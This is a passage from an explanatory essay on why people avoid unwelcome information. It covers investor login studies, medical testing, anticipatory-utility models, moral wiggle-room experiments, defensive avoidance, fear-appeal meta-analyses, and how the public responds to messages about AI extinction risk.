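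Not all active British traders show the meerkat effect. Those in Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' sample, which was much larger than Gherzi and colleagues', logged in less the further the FTSE 100 fell, at least in the days after a purchase. Gherzi and colleagues' data run from 2004 to 2009 and include the financial crisis, while Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' begin in 2012, after it. The severity of the news may therefore matter as much as the kind of investor. People seem to look away from moderately bad news but look closely at very bad news.

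### Genetic tests and HIV results

Health news can be harder to face than investment news because it may be about one's own death. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, a fatal brain disorder. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show who will develop the disease and costs little, yet few people at risk take it before they have symptoms.

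No treatment prevents the disease, but the test could still improve decisions about having children, saving and retiring. Oster and colleagues found that people who know they have the disease make these decisions quite differently, while untested people are too optimistic about their chances and live much as if they did not have it. This suggests that untested people lose a real benefit by not knowing.

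However, people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, which a simple ostrich effect would not predict. Ignorance may protect a person only while she can still believe she is well, and early symptoms make that difficult. The investors who logged in during the worst of 2008 may have been in a similar position.

Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, shows that the reluctance to know can be weak. In rural Malawi, Thornton offered people who had taken an HIV test randomly assigned payments for collecting their results. With no payment, 34 percent collected them. Even the smallest payment roughly doubled that share, so a small sum was enough to bring in about half of the people who would otherwise have stayed away.

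People may have stayed away for reasons other than fear. Some probably didn't want to make the journey, and others may have worried about what neighbours would think, in which case the money gave them an innocent reason to go. The result also doesn't show that avoidance is always weak. About a third of those offered the smallest payment still didn't come, and some people in Ganguly and Tasoff's herpes experiment gave up money to avoid knowing. Learning their status also changed people's behaviour less than one might hope. Sexually active people who learned they had HIV were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had it and didn't learn, but on average they bought only two more.

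### From a portfolio to a shared threat

Looking away from a portfolio may be sensible. Small investors tend to sell after prices drop and then fail to buy back before the recovery. Sicherman and colleagues found that their ostriches traded less in falling markets than other investors. This may have saved some of them from that mistake, but the researchers did not compare the investors' returns, so nobody knows. A retirement saver who ignores a bad week loses little, because she can catch up with one login a month later. The same habit is much more dangerous for a person with an overdraft or an untreated illness.

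Karlsson and colleagues expected the effect to extend well beyond finance. Their examples include parents who put off having a child tested and an executive who doesn't investigate the warning signs in a deal. In each case, the matter is the person's own and they could get a definite answer by asking. A threat such as climate change or AI catastrophe offers no such answer, and a person can read about it for weeks without learning what will happen to her.

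This makes the ostrich effect much harder to test for a shared threat. The login studies work because the market rises on some days and falls on others, so researchers can compare how the same person treats good and bad news when looking takes the same effort. They can't make that comparison for someone who never reads about AI catastrophe. Researchers could offer people a reassuring report and an alarming one of equal length, and see whether they open the alarming one less often. But people might also prefer the reassuring report because they find it more credible.

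The motive for avoiding bad news could well carry over to shared threats, where people may have less reason to look. An investor has a practical reason to check her account because she can act on what she finds. A private citizen can usually do very little alone about a global danger, so even mild dread might be enough to make her stop reading about it. But boredom would be enough too, so her not reading is weaker evidence of dread than an unopened bank statement would be.

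The effect also seems too small to be the main explanation for public inattention. A drop of about 10 percent in logins the day after a market fall can't explain why most people rarely look at a subject at all. And very bad news drew investors back to their accounts in 2008, when the losses were sudden and front-page news. A danger that grows slowly may never produce news that sudden and prominent, or may do so only when it is too late to do much.

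## Why not knowing can be worth something: dread and excuses

An investor who skips a login after a bad day usually gives up very little. The woman in the earlier decision example has more to lose by not knowing. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a threat that would cost her 100, she can protect herself for 30, and finding out first would save her 14 on average. She has reason to refuse to find out only if knowing has a drawback that this calculation leaves out. Economists have studied two such drawbacks in detail: knowing can cause dread, and it can take away an excuse.

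### When certainty hurts more than suspicion

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread that a person feels now about what she believes will happen later. Caplin and Leahy (2001) added these feelings to the standard theory in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*. In their model, as Golman and colleagues summarize it, a person's utility depends partly on how likely she thinks various future outcomes are. Someone who takes a diagnostic test therefore risks learning that she is ill and then spending months worrying about how the illness will develop, which the test can't tell her.

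Dread alone doesn't explain why people avoid information, because staying ignorant doesn't get rid of it. The woman who doesn't look still thinks there is a 20 percent chance of the threat. If her dread is proportional to the probability q that she assigns to the threat, we can write her anticipatory utility as v(q) = −100q. Her utility is then −20 if she doesn't look. If she looks, there is a 20 percent chance that it falls to −100 and an 80 percent chance that it rises to 0, so it is also −20 on average.

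The same is true of unreliable evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, implies that a person's estimate after looking must on average equal her estimate before. If she expected the evidence to raise it, she should have raised it already. The source described earlier detects 80 percent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. She gets an alarm 24 percent of the time, and it raises her estimate to about 67 percent. Otherwise her estimate falls to about 5 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is her original 20 percent. So as long as dread is proportional to probability, no source can make her feel worse on average.

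She can expect to feel worse only if v is concave, meaning that each further rise in the probability hurts more than the last. In symbols, if q′ is her estimate after looking and E is the average over everything she might find, concavity gives

E[v(q′)] ≤ v(E[q′]) = v(q)

For example, let v(q) = −100q². Her dread rises by 4 as q goes from 0 to 20 percent, but by 36 as q goes from 80 percent to certainty. Her dread stays at 4 if she doesn't look, while looking gives her a 20 percent chance of suffering 100, which is 20 on average. Looking therefore adds an average of 16 in dread, which outweighs its practical benefit of 14, so she doesn't look. If her dread were slightly weaker, she would.

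| Anticipatory utility | Dread if she doesn't look | Average dread if she looks | Emotional cost of looking | Practical gain | Does she look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100q | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| −80q² | 3.2 | 16 | 12.8 | 14 | Yes |
| −100q² | 4 | 20 | 16 | 14 | No |
| −100√q | 44.7 | 20 | −24.7 | 14 | Yes |

The last row describes someone who can't bear suspense. Her dread shoots up at the first suspicion and rises slowly after that, so she would want to know even if she could do nothing about it.

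Some people seem to suffer more from uncertainty than from bad news. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Smith and colleagues, who followed people for six months after operations that diverted their bowels. Patients whose operation was irreversible became steadily happier, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might later have the operation reversed started out slightly happier and became much more miserable. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the patients were not choosing whether to know anything. But Golman and colleagues add that people often misjudge how information will affect their anxiety. People decide whether to look away based on the dread they expect, so they may avoid news that would have been a relief.

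### The less a person can do, the stronger the pull to look away

The practical gain from looking depends on what the woman can do about the threat. If protection still costs 30 but prevents only half the loss, learning that the threat is real saves her 20 instead of 70, and the information is worth only 4. Any dread stronger than −25q² then makes her look away. If nothing can protect her, the information has no practical value, and she looks away if her dread is concave at all. Information is also less valuable when protection is very cheap, because she would buy protection without looking, but then her ignorance does little harm.

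Whether she looks also depends on her initial estimate. With dread of −80q² and the original protection, she looks only if she puts the probability between 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Outside that range, she is too sure of what she will do for the information to make up for the dread.

All of this assumes that protection prevents the loss without relieving the dread. If buying protection also calmed her, bad news would cause her no lasting dread and she would have no reason to avoid it. The economist Botond Kőszegi made a similar prediction in a 2003 model of patients who get utility from believing they are healthy. According to Golman and colleagues' summary, patients in the model avoid diagnosis more when the possible illness is more serious, but don't avoid it when the illness is perfectly treatable.

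Studies of medical testing mostly show that people are less willing to learn about a risk when little can be done about it. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi found that 33 to 47 percent of people were willing to take a genetic test when no treatment existed, and 80 to 93 percent when one did. In a survey by Emanuel and colleagues, 39 percent said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer, and this answer was more common among people who thought there wasn't much anyone could do to prevent it.

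The effect of having a treatment on people's willingness to be tested is weaker evidence for dread than it looks. Standard theory also predicts that people will be more willing to take a test when they can act on the result. Without a treatment, it predicts that they will be indifferent, and indifferent people might decline just to save themselves the trouble. A study by Ferrer and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it measured the expected feeling separately. People who thought bad news would devastate them wanted the information less, unless they believed they could reduce the risk.

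### Optimism and attention

The concavity condition applies to someone who updates by Bayes' rule and whose dread depends only on how likely she thinks the threat is. Two other models each drop one of these assumptions, and in both, people can avoid information even when dread is proportional to probability.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) dropped the first. In their theory of optimal expectations, people hold the beliefs that make them best off overall. Optimism feels good now, but it can lead to disappointment and worse decisions later. Suppose the true probability of the threat is 20 percent and the woman lets herself believe it is 5 percent. She would do nothing at either figure, so the false belief doesn't affect her decision. With v(q) = −100q², it cuts her dread from 4 to 0.25. If the true probability were 50 percent, the same belief would stop her buying protection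 worth 20 to her on average. The theory therefore predicts that people will be most optimistic when their beliefs don't affect what they do.

Optimists have a reason to avoid information because the truth will usually disappoint them. On average, looking would bring the woman's estimate back up from 5 to 20 percent. But by her own estimate, good and bad news should balance out, so she has a reason to look away only if she half suspects that the estimate is too low. In the model, people take the true odds into account when they choose what to believe, and a real person would somehow have to do the same without noticing.

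Some experiments still fit the optimism account. Budescu and Fischer offered people a prize that depended on two events, one likely and one unlikely. People preferred to learn about the likely event first, which let them stay hopeful for longer. Eil and Rao gave participants early hints about how they had scored on an IQ test or how attractive others found them. Those who got worse hints than they expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid to avoid it. The untested members of Huntington families also seem optimistic, since they live much as if they did not have the disease.

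In *Information Gaps*, Golman and Loewenstein (2018) dropped the second assumption. In their theory, utility depends on people's beliefs and on how much attention they pay to them. An information gap is a specific question that a person is aware of but can't yet answer. News attracts attention because it is surprising, which gives the belief more weight. Suppose the woman's dread is proportional to the probability, but doubles when she pays attention to the threat. Her dread is 20 if she doesn't look and averages 40 if she does, because looking gives her a 20 percent chance of suffering 200. The extra 20 outweighs the practical gain of 14.

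This could explain why some investors didn't log in to see a loss they already knew about. Logging in would not have changed their estimate of anything, so a theory in which dread depends only on probability cannot explain their behaviour. A finding by Falk and Zimmermann also suggests that attention matters. People who might be about to receive electric shocks were more inclined to avoid finding out whether they would when they could distract themselves with a quiz.

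The information-gap theory also explains curiosity, since an open question can hold a person's attention until she answers it. In the experiments in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021), people wanted information more when it seemed important, even if they couldn't use it for any decision. They also wanted it more when the question had come up recently and when they expected the answer to be favourable. So a person could be eager to answer one question but reluctant to answer an equally important one because she expects bad news.

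### The hidden-payoff game

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a game to study this, and most later experiments use some version of it. The game has four steps.

1. The researchers pair each decision-maker with an anonymous partner and ask her to choose between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5.
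2. They tell her that her partner will get either $1 or $5, depending on her choice and on which of two equally likely versions of the game she is playing. They don't tell her which version it is.
3. She can click a button to find out. This costs nothing.
4. She chooses A or B, whether or not she has clicked.

| Her choice | Conflicting version: she gets / partner gets | Aligned version: she gets / partner gets |
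|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

A second group plays the conflicting version with all the payoffs visible from the start. This shows how many people will give up a dollar when they know it earns their partner four.

Anyone willing to make that sacrifice should click the button, because she can then choose B if the interests conflict and take the $6 with a clear conscience if they don't. The button is useless only to someone who would choose A regardless. Yet 44 percent of Dana and colleagues' participants left the payoffs hidden, and people behaved less generously than those who could see all the payoffs. They argued that hidden payoffs give people moral "wiggle room". A person who doesn't know that she has hurt her partner can keep the extra dollar and still think of herself as fair.

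She could instead be trying to look good to the researchers. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the game double-blind, a procedure meant to stop the experimenters from linking choices to individuals, and confirmed the result. Self-image is therefore the more likely concern, at least among people who avoided the information on purpose.

Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 percent of people chose not to know, and that the option of not knowing reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. Two of the researchers give the underlying shares in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. With the payoffs visible 55 percent chose generously, and with the payoffs hidden 39 percent did.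 (They also write that 60 percent of those who stayed ignorant chose selfishly when it hurt their partner. That is hard to square with the other figures, which imply that nearly all of them did.)

The rate of ignorance varies widely between studies. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies and found rates from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44. Some experiments, including ones with Norwegian participants and ones about donations, found no effect, and nobody has a good explanation for this. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, an online experiment with a more varied group than the usual students, also raised doubts about how robust the effect is. A figure such as 40 percent therefore describes a typical laboratory game better than it describes people in general.

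### How much of the ignorance is self-image

A participant may leave the button alone because she is in a hurry or hasn't understood what it does, rather than because she wants an excuse. Once she has left the payoffs hidden, A is the obvious choice, because it certainly pays her more and is as likely to help her partner as to hurt him. Generosity would therefore fall whatever the reason for her ignorance.

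Vu and colleagues tried to separate these motives by comparing people who clicked to see the payoffs with people who were shown them automatically. Those who clicked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously. The researchers argue in Scientific American that there would have been no difference if confusion, laziness or indifference had been the only cause of ignorance. This is right about confusion, which should affect generous and selfish people alike, but not about indifference. People who don't care about their partner have no reason to click, so those who do click will be more generous than average even if nobody wants an excuse.

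By a rough calculation, nearly half of the people who stay ignorant would presumably have been generous if someone had told them the payoffs. If 60 percent click and 62 percent of them choose generously, about 37 people in every 100 look and are generous. When people have no choice about knowing, about 55 in every 100 are generous. The difference is 18 people, out of the 40 who stay ignorant. We can't tell from the figures whether those 18 were protecting their self-image or just not paying attention.

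Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this in six studies with 6,421 participants. In their control version, the money that would have gone to the decision-maker went to another stranger, so she could not gain at a partner's expense and had no selfishness to excuse. Between 41 and 56 percent still left the payoffs hidden, compared with 62 to 73 percent when their own money was at stake. Exley and Kessler attribute only the difference, 14 to 34 percent of the ignorance in the original game, to concern about image.

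To test whether people are less attentive when the money isn't theirs, Exley and Kessler ran another control in which the decision-maker received both payments, and 55 percent still didn't look. Much of the remaining ignorance seems to come from how the game presents the choice. When participants first had to say explicitly whether they wanted to see the payoffs, ignorance in the standard game fell from 65 to 21 percent. An excuse may feel less convincing when people have to ask for it openly. But in the control version with payoffs that required no trade-off between the two strangers, ignorance fell almost as sharply, from 45 to 20 percent, which points to inattention or confusion.

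*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports on 878 people who each made three kinds of decision over ten days. The first kind divided money between the participant and a charity. The other two divided it between two charities. In one of these, the fairer option was less efficient, and in the other, one option was plainly better. About 23 percent left the payoffs hidden when their own money was at stake, 20 percent when they had to weigh fairness against efficiency, and 13 percent when one option was plainly better. When people's own money was at stake, 41 percent of the choices to leave the payoffs hidden came from people who did so only in that kind of decision. Another 33 percent came from people who did so in all three kinds and were probably not paying attention, and 19 percent came from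 people who seemed to dislike making trade-offs.

Many in the 41 percent had no obvious need for an excuse, because they also chose selfishly when they had full information. Leaving them out reduces the share to 21 percent.

| Study | Ignorance that counts as protecting one's image | Share of ignorant choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exley and Kessler | The excess over decisions about strangers' money | 14–34% |
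| tho Pesch and colleagues | The excess over decisions about two charities | 9% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | Choices by people who ignored payoffs only when their own money was at stake | 41% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | The same, leaving out people who were openly selfish or hard to classify | 21% |

Excuses therefore seem to account for perhaps a fifth to a third of the ignorance in these games. The percentages are only rough, because both sets of researchers infer motives from behaviour, and people in tho Pesch and colleagues' experiment became less likely to ignore the payoffs as the days went on. The sums of money were also small. Exley and Kessler found a similar share when they multiplied the payments by ten, but participants could still gain only a dollar, much less than is at stake for someone whose career or way of life depends on not knowing.

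### Other reasons for not knowing

Deliberate ignorance can also have good motives. In *Homo ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel sorted the reasons for choosing not to know into six broad groups. The examples below of the patient, the speaker and the union leader come from Golman and colleagues.

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Avoiding painful feelings or regret | A cancer patient doesn't ask about her prognosis, so that she can keep hoping |
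| Keeping suspense or surprise | A reader doesn't turn to the last page of a detective novel |
| Performing better | A nervous speaker doesn't watch a video of his previous talk |
| Gaining a strategic advantage | A union leader doesn't poll the members before bargaining |
| Being fair | An examiner marks papers without seeing the students' names |
| Coping with too much information | A commuter ignores most of the day's news |

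Dread belongs in the first group. Excuses fit best in the fourth, although the opponent may be the person making the excuse. Golman and colleagues describe someone who would rather not learn how unhealthy a piece of cake is, because knowing would make it harder to justify eating it.

Ignorance can help people behave better. Knowing students' names might help an examiner guess which of them usually do well, but it would also tempt her to mark her favourites generously. A few people similarly use ignorance to guard against their own selfishness. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which participants could hide their own payoffs from themselves, and some did so to be kind without being tempted to act selfishly. They add that this is rare and often disappears when the researchers change the game slightly.

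### What could count against these explanations

If beliefs can have any emotional value at all, a theorist can explain any choice after the fact. The theorist can say that people who look away have concave dread, people who look have convex dread, and people who do neither consistently have something in between. Caplin took up this problem. In the slides for a 2011 lecture, *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, he recalled that his interest was purely conceptual at first, but that he became "obsessed with testability".

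To test whether dread explains avoidance, researchers need to specify the shape of the dread before seeing what people choose. The simplest version, in which everyone has concave dread about everything, fails because it implies that people would refuse any information they can't use. Eliaz and Schotter found that some participants paid to learn which of two situations they were in, even though the same decision was best in both. Golman and colleagues say that concavity predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe.

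Quadratic dread also implies that more people should accept a less accurate test. Suppose the woman faces a 20 percent chance of an untreatable disease and v(q) = −100q². A perfect test would increase her dread by 16 on average, while the less reliable source described earlier would increase it by only about 7. Yaniv and colleagues varied both the accuracy of their test and how common the disease was, and neither affected how many people wanted the test. Golman and colleagues suggest that hope and worry may have cancelled out, or that people differ too much for a pattern to show. Either could be true, but the result doesn't support quadratic dread.

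Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler (2006) raised a more general difficulty with models that add anticipatory feelings to expected utility. In these models, whether a person dislikes information doesn't depend on how likely she thinks the bad outcome is. If nothing can be done, a woman with concave dread would rather not know whether she puts the risk at 2 percent or 90 percent. Yet people seem to avoid information more when they expect the worst. In one study, women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. The information-gap theory fits this pattern better, because it predicts that people will avoid questions they expect to have bad answers.

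Self-image is also a belief, so the excuse account is open to the same objection. But it has held up reasonably well in tests that could have disproved it. If the account is right, people should be more willing to look when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse. They were in Exley and Kessler's control, though by less than many had expected. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers in two studies asked people whether they wanted more information only after they had revealed how altruistic they were. By then it was no use pretending that they would have been generous, and 80 percent were willing to look.

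Dread and the wish for an excuse should also have opposite effects when people learn that they can help. People who stay ignorant out of dread should become more willing to look, because the information is now useful to them, while people who want an excuse should become less willing, because being able to help at some sacrifice creates the obligation they want to escape. Telling householders near a river that a cheap pump would save their own cellars should therefore get more of them to open the flood map, but telling them that they ought to pay for a wall to protect the village downstream might get fewer to open it.

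## Defensive avoidance: what people do with a threat they see no way to meet

A homeowner who learns that a cheap pump will keep her cellar dry has an easy decision. If the flood map instead shows water reaching the bedrooms, she can stay and risk losing the house, or sell it now at a loss that would use up her savings. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed a theory of decisions like this second one in the 1970s. They argued that people avoid thinking about a threat because every response to it looks bad. Some people refuse a test for a different reason, which is that they dread certainty.

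### Four questions about a warning

In *Emergency Decision Making*, Janis and Mann (1977) applied this theory, the conflict model, to disaster warnings. In the model, a person who receives a warning asks herself up to four questions, not necessarily in words, and her answers determine how she goes about deciding.

| Question | If no | If yes or maybe |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I don't change? | Unconflicted inertia: she carries on as before | She asks the next question |
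| Are the risks serious if I do change? | Unconflicted change: she takes the obvious way out | She asks the next question |
| Is there hope of a better solution? | Defensive avoidance: she evades the decision | She asks the next question |
| Is there time to find it? | Hypervigilance: she searches in a panic | Vigilance: she searches carefully, then decides |

If the homeowner thinks the danger is smaller than the map shows, she carries on as before. If the council offers to buy the house at its full price, she accepts without looking further. She is in conflict only when both staying and selling could ruin her. She then looks for a third option, such as raising the house on stilts, as long as she hopes to find one. Once she loses hope, anything more she learns can only remind her of the danger, so she avoids the subject. If she still has hope but the river is rising tonight, she may seize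 on the first escape she thinks of.

Janis and Mann regard only vigilance as a good way to decide. *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis* (Gendler, Birk and colleagues, 2022) lists its seven steps: finding the options, working out what one wants, weighing the consequences, searching for new information, accepting that information even when unwelcome, rechecking everything, and planning for what could go wrong. The researchers used these steps to score the decisions of 240 prospective parents in Israel whose unborn children had a heart defect that would need surgery.

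The parents rated themselves on each step, for a maximum total of 21. The 69 who decided to end the pregnancy averaged 18.5, while the 171 who decided to continue averaged 10.2. Of those who chose to continue, 59 percent looked for no further information about the defect, compared with 25 percent of those who chose to end it. Gendler and colleagues call the way the parents who continued made their decision non-vigilant and ineffective.

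That seems unfair to at least some of them. A couple whose religion forbids abortion would continue the pregnancy whatever they read, so further information has no value for that decision. Secular parents were more likely to score as vigilant, which fits this explanation. The religious couples may have felt no conflict, which is very different from having lost hope. Similarly, someone who reads nothing about AI catastrophe may just have answered no to the first question.

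### Procrastination, shifting responsibility and bolstering

Defensive avoidance takes three forms in the model. The homeowner may procrastinate, telling herself that she will think about the house after the summer. She may shift responsibility to her husband or the council. If she can do neither, she may turn to bolstering, which means settling on the least bad option and exaggerating its merits. For example, she might decide to stay because the house has stood for a century and she could never find another view like it.

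All of these can also be reasonable. The council may be about to publish a better survey, her husband may be an engineer, and the view may be worth the risk. One way to tell whether she is avoiding the threat is to see how she responds to new information. When a neighbour mentions that he raised his own house for a modest sum, she will probably want the builder's number if she has thought the matter through, but is more likely to change the subject if she is avoiding it.

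Researchers usually measure these habits with the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which has 22 statements grouped into four scales. People score each statement 0 if it is not true of them, 1 if somewhat true and 2 if very true, according to *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders*.

| Scale | Statements | What a high scorer does |
|---|---|---|
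| Vigilance | 6 | Gathers information and compares the options |
| Hypervigilance | 5 | Feels under time pressure and decides in a rush |
| Buck-passing | 6 | Lets other people decide |
| Procrastination | 5 | Delays, even after making a decision |

There is no scale for bolstering, and one would be hard to write because people who have talked themselves into an option will sincerely report that they chose well. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* comes closer to measuring it by observing people while they decide. It reports on "coherence shifting", in which people change their view of the options' features before they choose, so that one option starts to look clearly better. Among about 60 participants, those who did this more found the decision less difficult (a correlation of −0.34) and rated themselves as less hypervigilant (−0.31). Bolstering may well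 calm people, although correlations of this size in a small sample are weak evidence.

The scales may not be entirely distinct either. According to *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences*, the Chinese version replaces the original's separate procrastination and hypervigilance scales with a single scale for hesitation. A bigger problem for studying threats is that the statements are about decisions in general. Someone who puts off everything will score high on procrastination, but a decisive surgeon who can't bear to think about one particular danger will score low. One statement, about feeling pessimistic that a good solution can be found, counts towards the hypervigilance score, even though losing hope leads to defensive avoidance in the conflict model.

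### Managing the fear instead of the danger

The communication researcher Kim Witte made a similar prediction about frightening messages in her 1992 extended parallel process model. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes the steps. A person who sees a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If the threat seems minor, she ignores the warning. If it seems serious, she judges whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she acts to control the danger; otherwise, she controls her fear instead. For example, a driver who doesn't believe she can stop texting at the wheel may persuade herself that she can text safely.

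Witte's model and the conflict model agree about the person who sees a serious threat and no way to meet it, but they differ about the person who sees an easy remedy. Witte counts her as a success because she protects herself. Janis and Mann would worry that she has taken the first remedy on offer without checking whether it is any good. Their model also accounts for the losses a remedy might bring. A homeowner could be certain that selling would remove the danger, and that she could manage the sale, and still avoid the decision because selling would ruin her.

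In the 1950s, Janis and Seymour Feshbach had described people who responded to alarming messages by losing interest, forgetting what they had heard or playing down the threat. Their work led to a simpler theory, that moderate fear persuades people but strong fear puts them off. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this theory on 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of fear, and found that strong fear was no less effective than moderate fear. So if frightening messages do make people defensive, the amount of fear is probably not the reason. A lack of hope or efficacy, the explanation both later theories give, is more plausible.

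### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues' main result is that frightening messages work. They combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, and compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The average person who saw the frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

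Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two claims about efficacy. The strong claim is that a frightening message backfires if it doesn't assure people that they can protect themselves. The weak claim is that a message without that assurance has a smaller effect, or none. Their results support only the weak claim, and they conclude that nobody has identified any circumstances in which frightening messages backfire.

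Witte and Mike Allen's 2000 meta-analysis also supported the weak claim. They found that messages combining strong fear with strong efficacy changed behaviour most, and that those combining strong fear with weak efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. The two meta-analyses are compatible because a message can make some people defensive and still persuade others.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more pessimistic. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than thoughts or intentions. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the analysis as one that found negative effects.

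Part of the disagreement is about which studies to count. Peters and colleagues' criteria suit the theory better, but their six studies are too few to settle much. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but they recorded whether a message mentioned efficacy, not whether people believed they could meet the threat. A smoker who reads only that smoking kills already knows that she could stop, so we can learn little from her response about people who see no remedy.

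Experiments that tested the same kind of threat at two levels of efficacy are more informative. Tannenbaum and colleagues list 19 such pairs of results, from 16 articles. The table below summarizes them, giving each pair equal weight.

| Effect of the frightening message | Weak or no efficacy message | Strong efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| Median d | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Average d | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Pairs in which d was below zero | 9 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

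The results with weak efficacy are roughly what we would expect if fear alone had very little effect. Nine of them are negative, but most of the groups were small, the smallest with only 22 people. The largest group, with 1,540 people, had a clearly positive effect of 0.41. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference between the columns, since the effect was larger with strong efficacy in 16 of the 19 pairs. So efficacy matters a great deal, but it is still unproven that fear backfires without it.

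In a few individual studies, frightening messages do seem to have backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened people's belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. A stronger belief in that claim does not necessarily change whether people vaccinate. Good evidence about behaviour is scarce, even for vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour, in which the frightening content made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. In general, though, frightening messages led people to look for more information rather than avoid it.

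These experiments are seriously limited as evidence about avoidance because participants have to see the message, which in ordinary life they could throw away unread. An experiment can show that a homeowner doesn't dismiss a frightening map once she has read it, but not whether she would have opened the envelope it came in. Researchers also measured fear directly in only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, so it is often unclear how frightened people were.

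Most of the experiments were also about personal risks, such as smoking or unsafe driving. One exception in Tannenbaum and colleagues' list is a 1965 experiment by Powell that compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects were −0.52 for the listener, 0.84 for the family and 0.01 for the nation. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, which is too few to establish whether people care more about a threat to their families than about one to themselves or their country, or how they react to warnings about a danger to everyone.

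### Extinction messages and the fear of death

A private citizen who takes AI catastrophe seriously may well see no way to meet it. She can't inspect the systems, and one letter to a politician seems unlikely to matter. She might put off thinking about it until the experts agree, leave it to governments, or tell herself that the medical benefits will be worth the danger. Unlike a fatalist, she would still feel some conflict about it. This is conjecture, and a person could respond in any of these ways without being afraid.

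Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They therefore expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They want the public to demand protection against catastrophic risks from AI, but argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to achieve this.

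They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children did best, and extinction had the lowest score overall. (The abstract says that extinction came last in every demographic group, but the results section says it was last or second-last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.)

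This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show that they recoil from the subject of extinction. When people have to rank messages, one must come last, even if all of them are persuasive. People could also rank extinction last because they think it unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest two further reasons, that people underestimate exponential growth and that they have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The test can't distinguish these reasons from a fear of death.

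Some of their other results don't fit the mortality explanation very well. People in their focus groups often brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and messages about children were among the most effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which presumably also remind people of their own deaths, did better than those about extinction. The theory could explain the results about young people if another person's death is less threatening than one's own, but that doesn't explain the result for weapons.

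The research on mortality is also less secure than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest when they call the psychology well established. Terror management theory holds that people at first push away reminders of death and respond to them only later, so messages that mention death should work better after a delay. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this prediction and two others from the theory, using a database of 248 studies, 89 of which mentioned death, and found no support for any of the three.

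Attempts to repeat a classic experiment have also failed. In the original, thinking about death made Americans favour a writer who praised their country over one who criticized it. The replication project Many Labs 4 repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories and found essentially no effect. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. Even if they are right, favouring a patriotic writer is very different from ignoring a warning about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

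Low efficacy could explain why extinction messages do poorly at least as well as the reminder of death does. In the focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they had in mind something they could do. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same extinction warning with and without a believable action to take, and letting them decide whether to read more. Offering an action should make people more willing to read on if low efficacy is the problem, but should make much less difference if the problem is the reminder of death.

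### A Harvard audience before and after a warning

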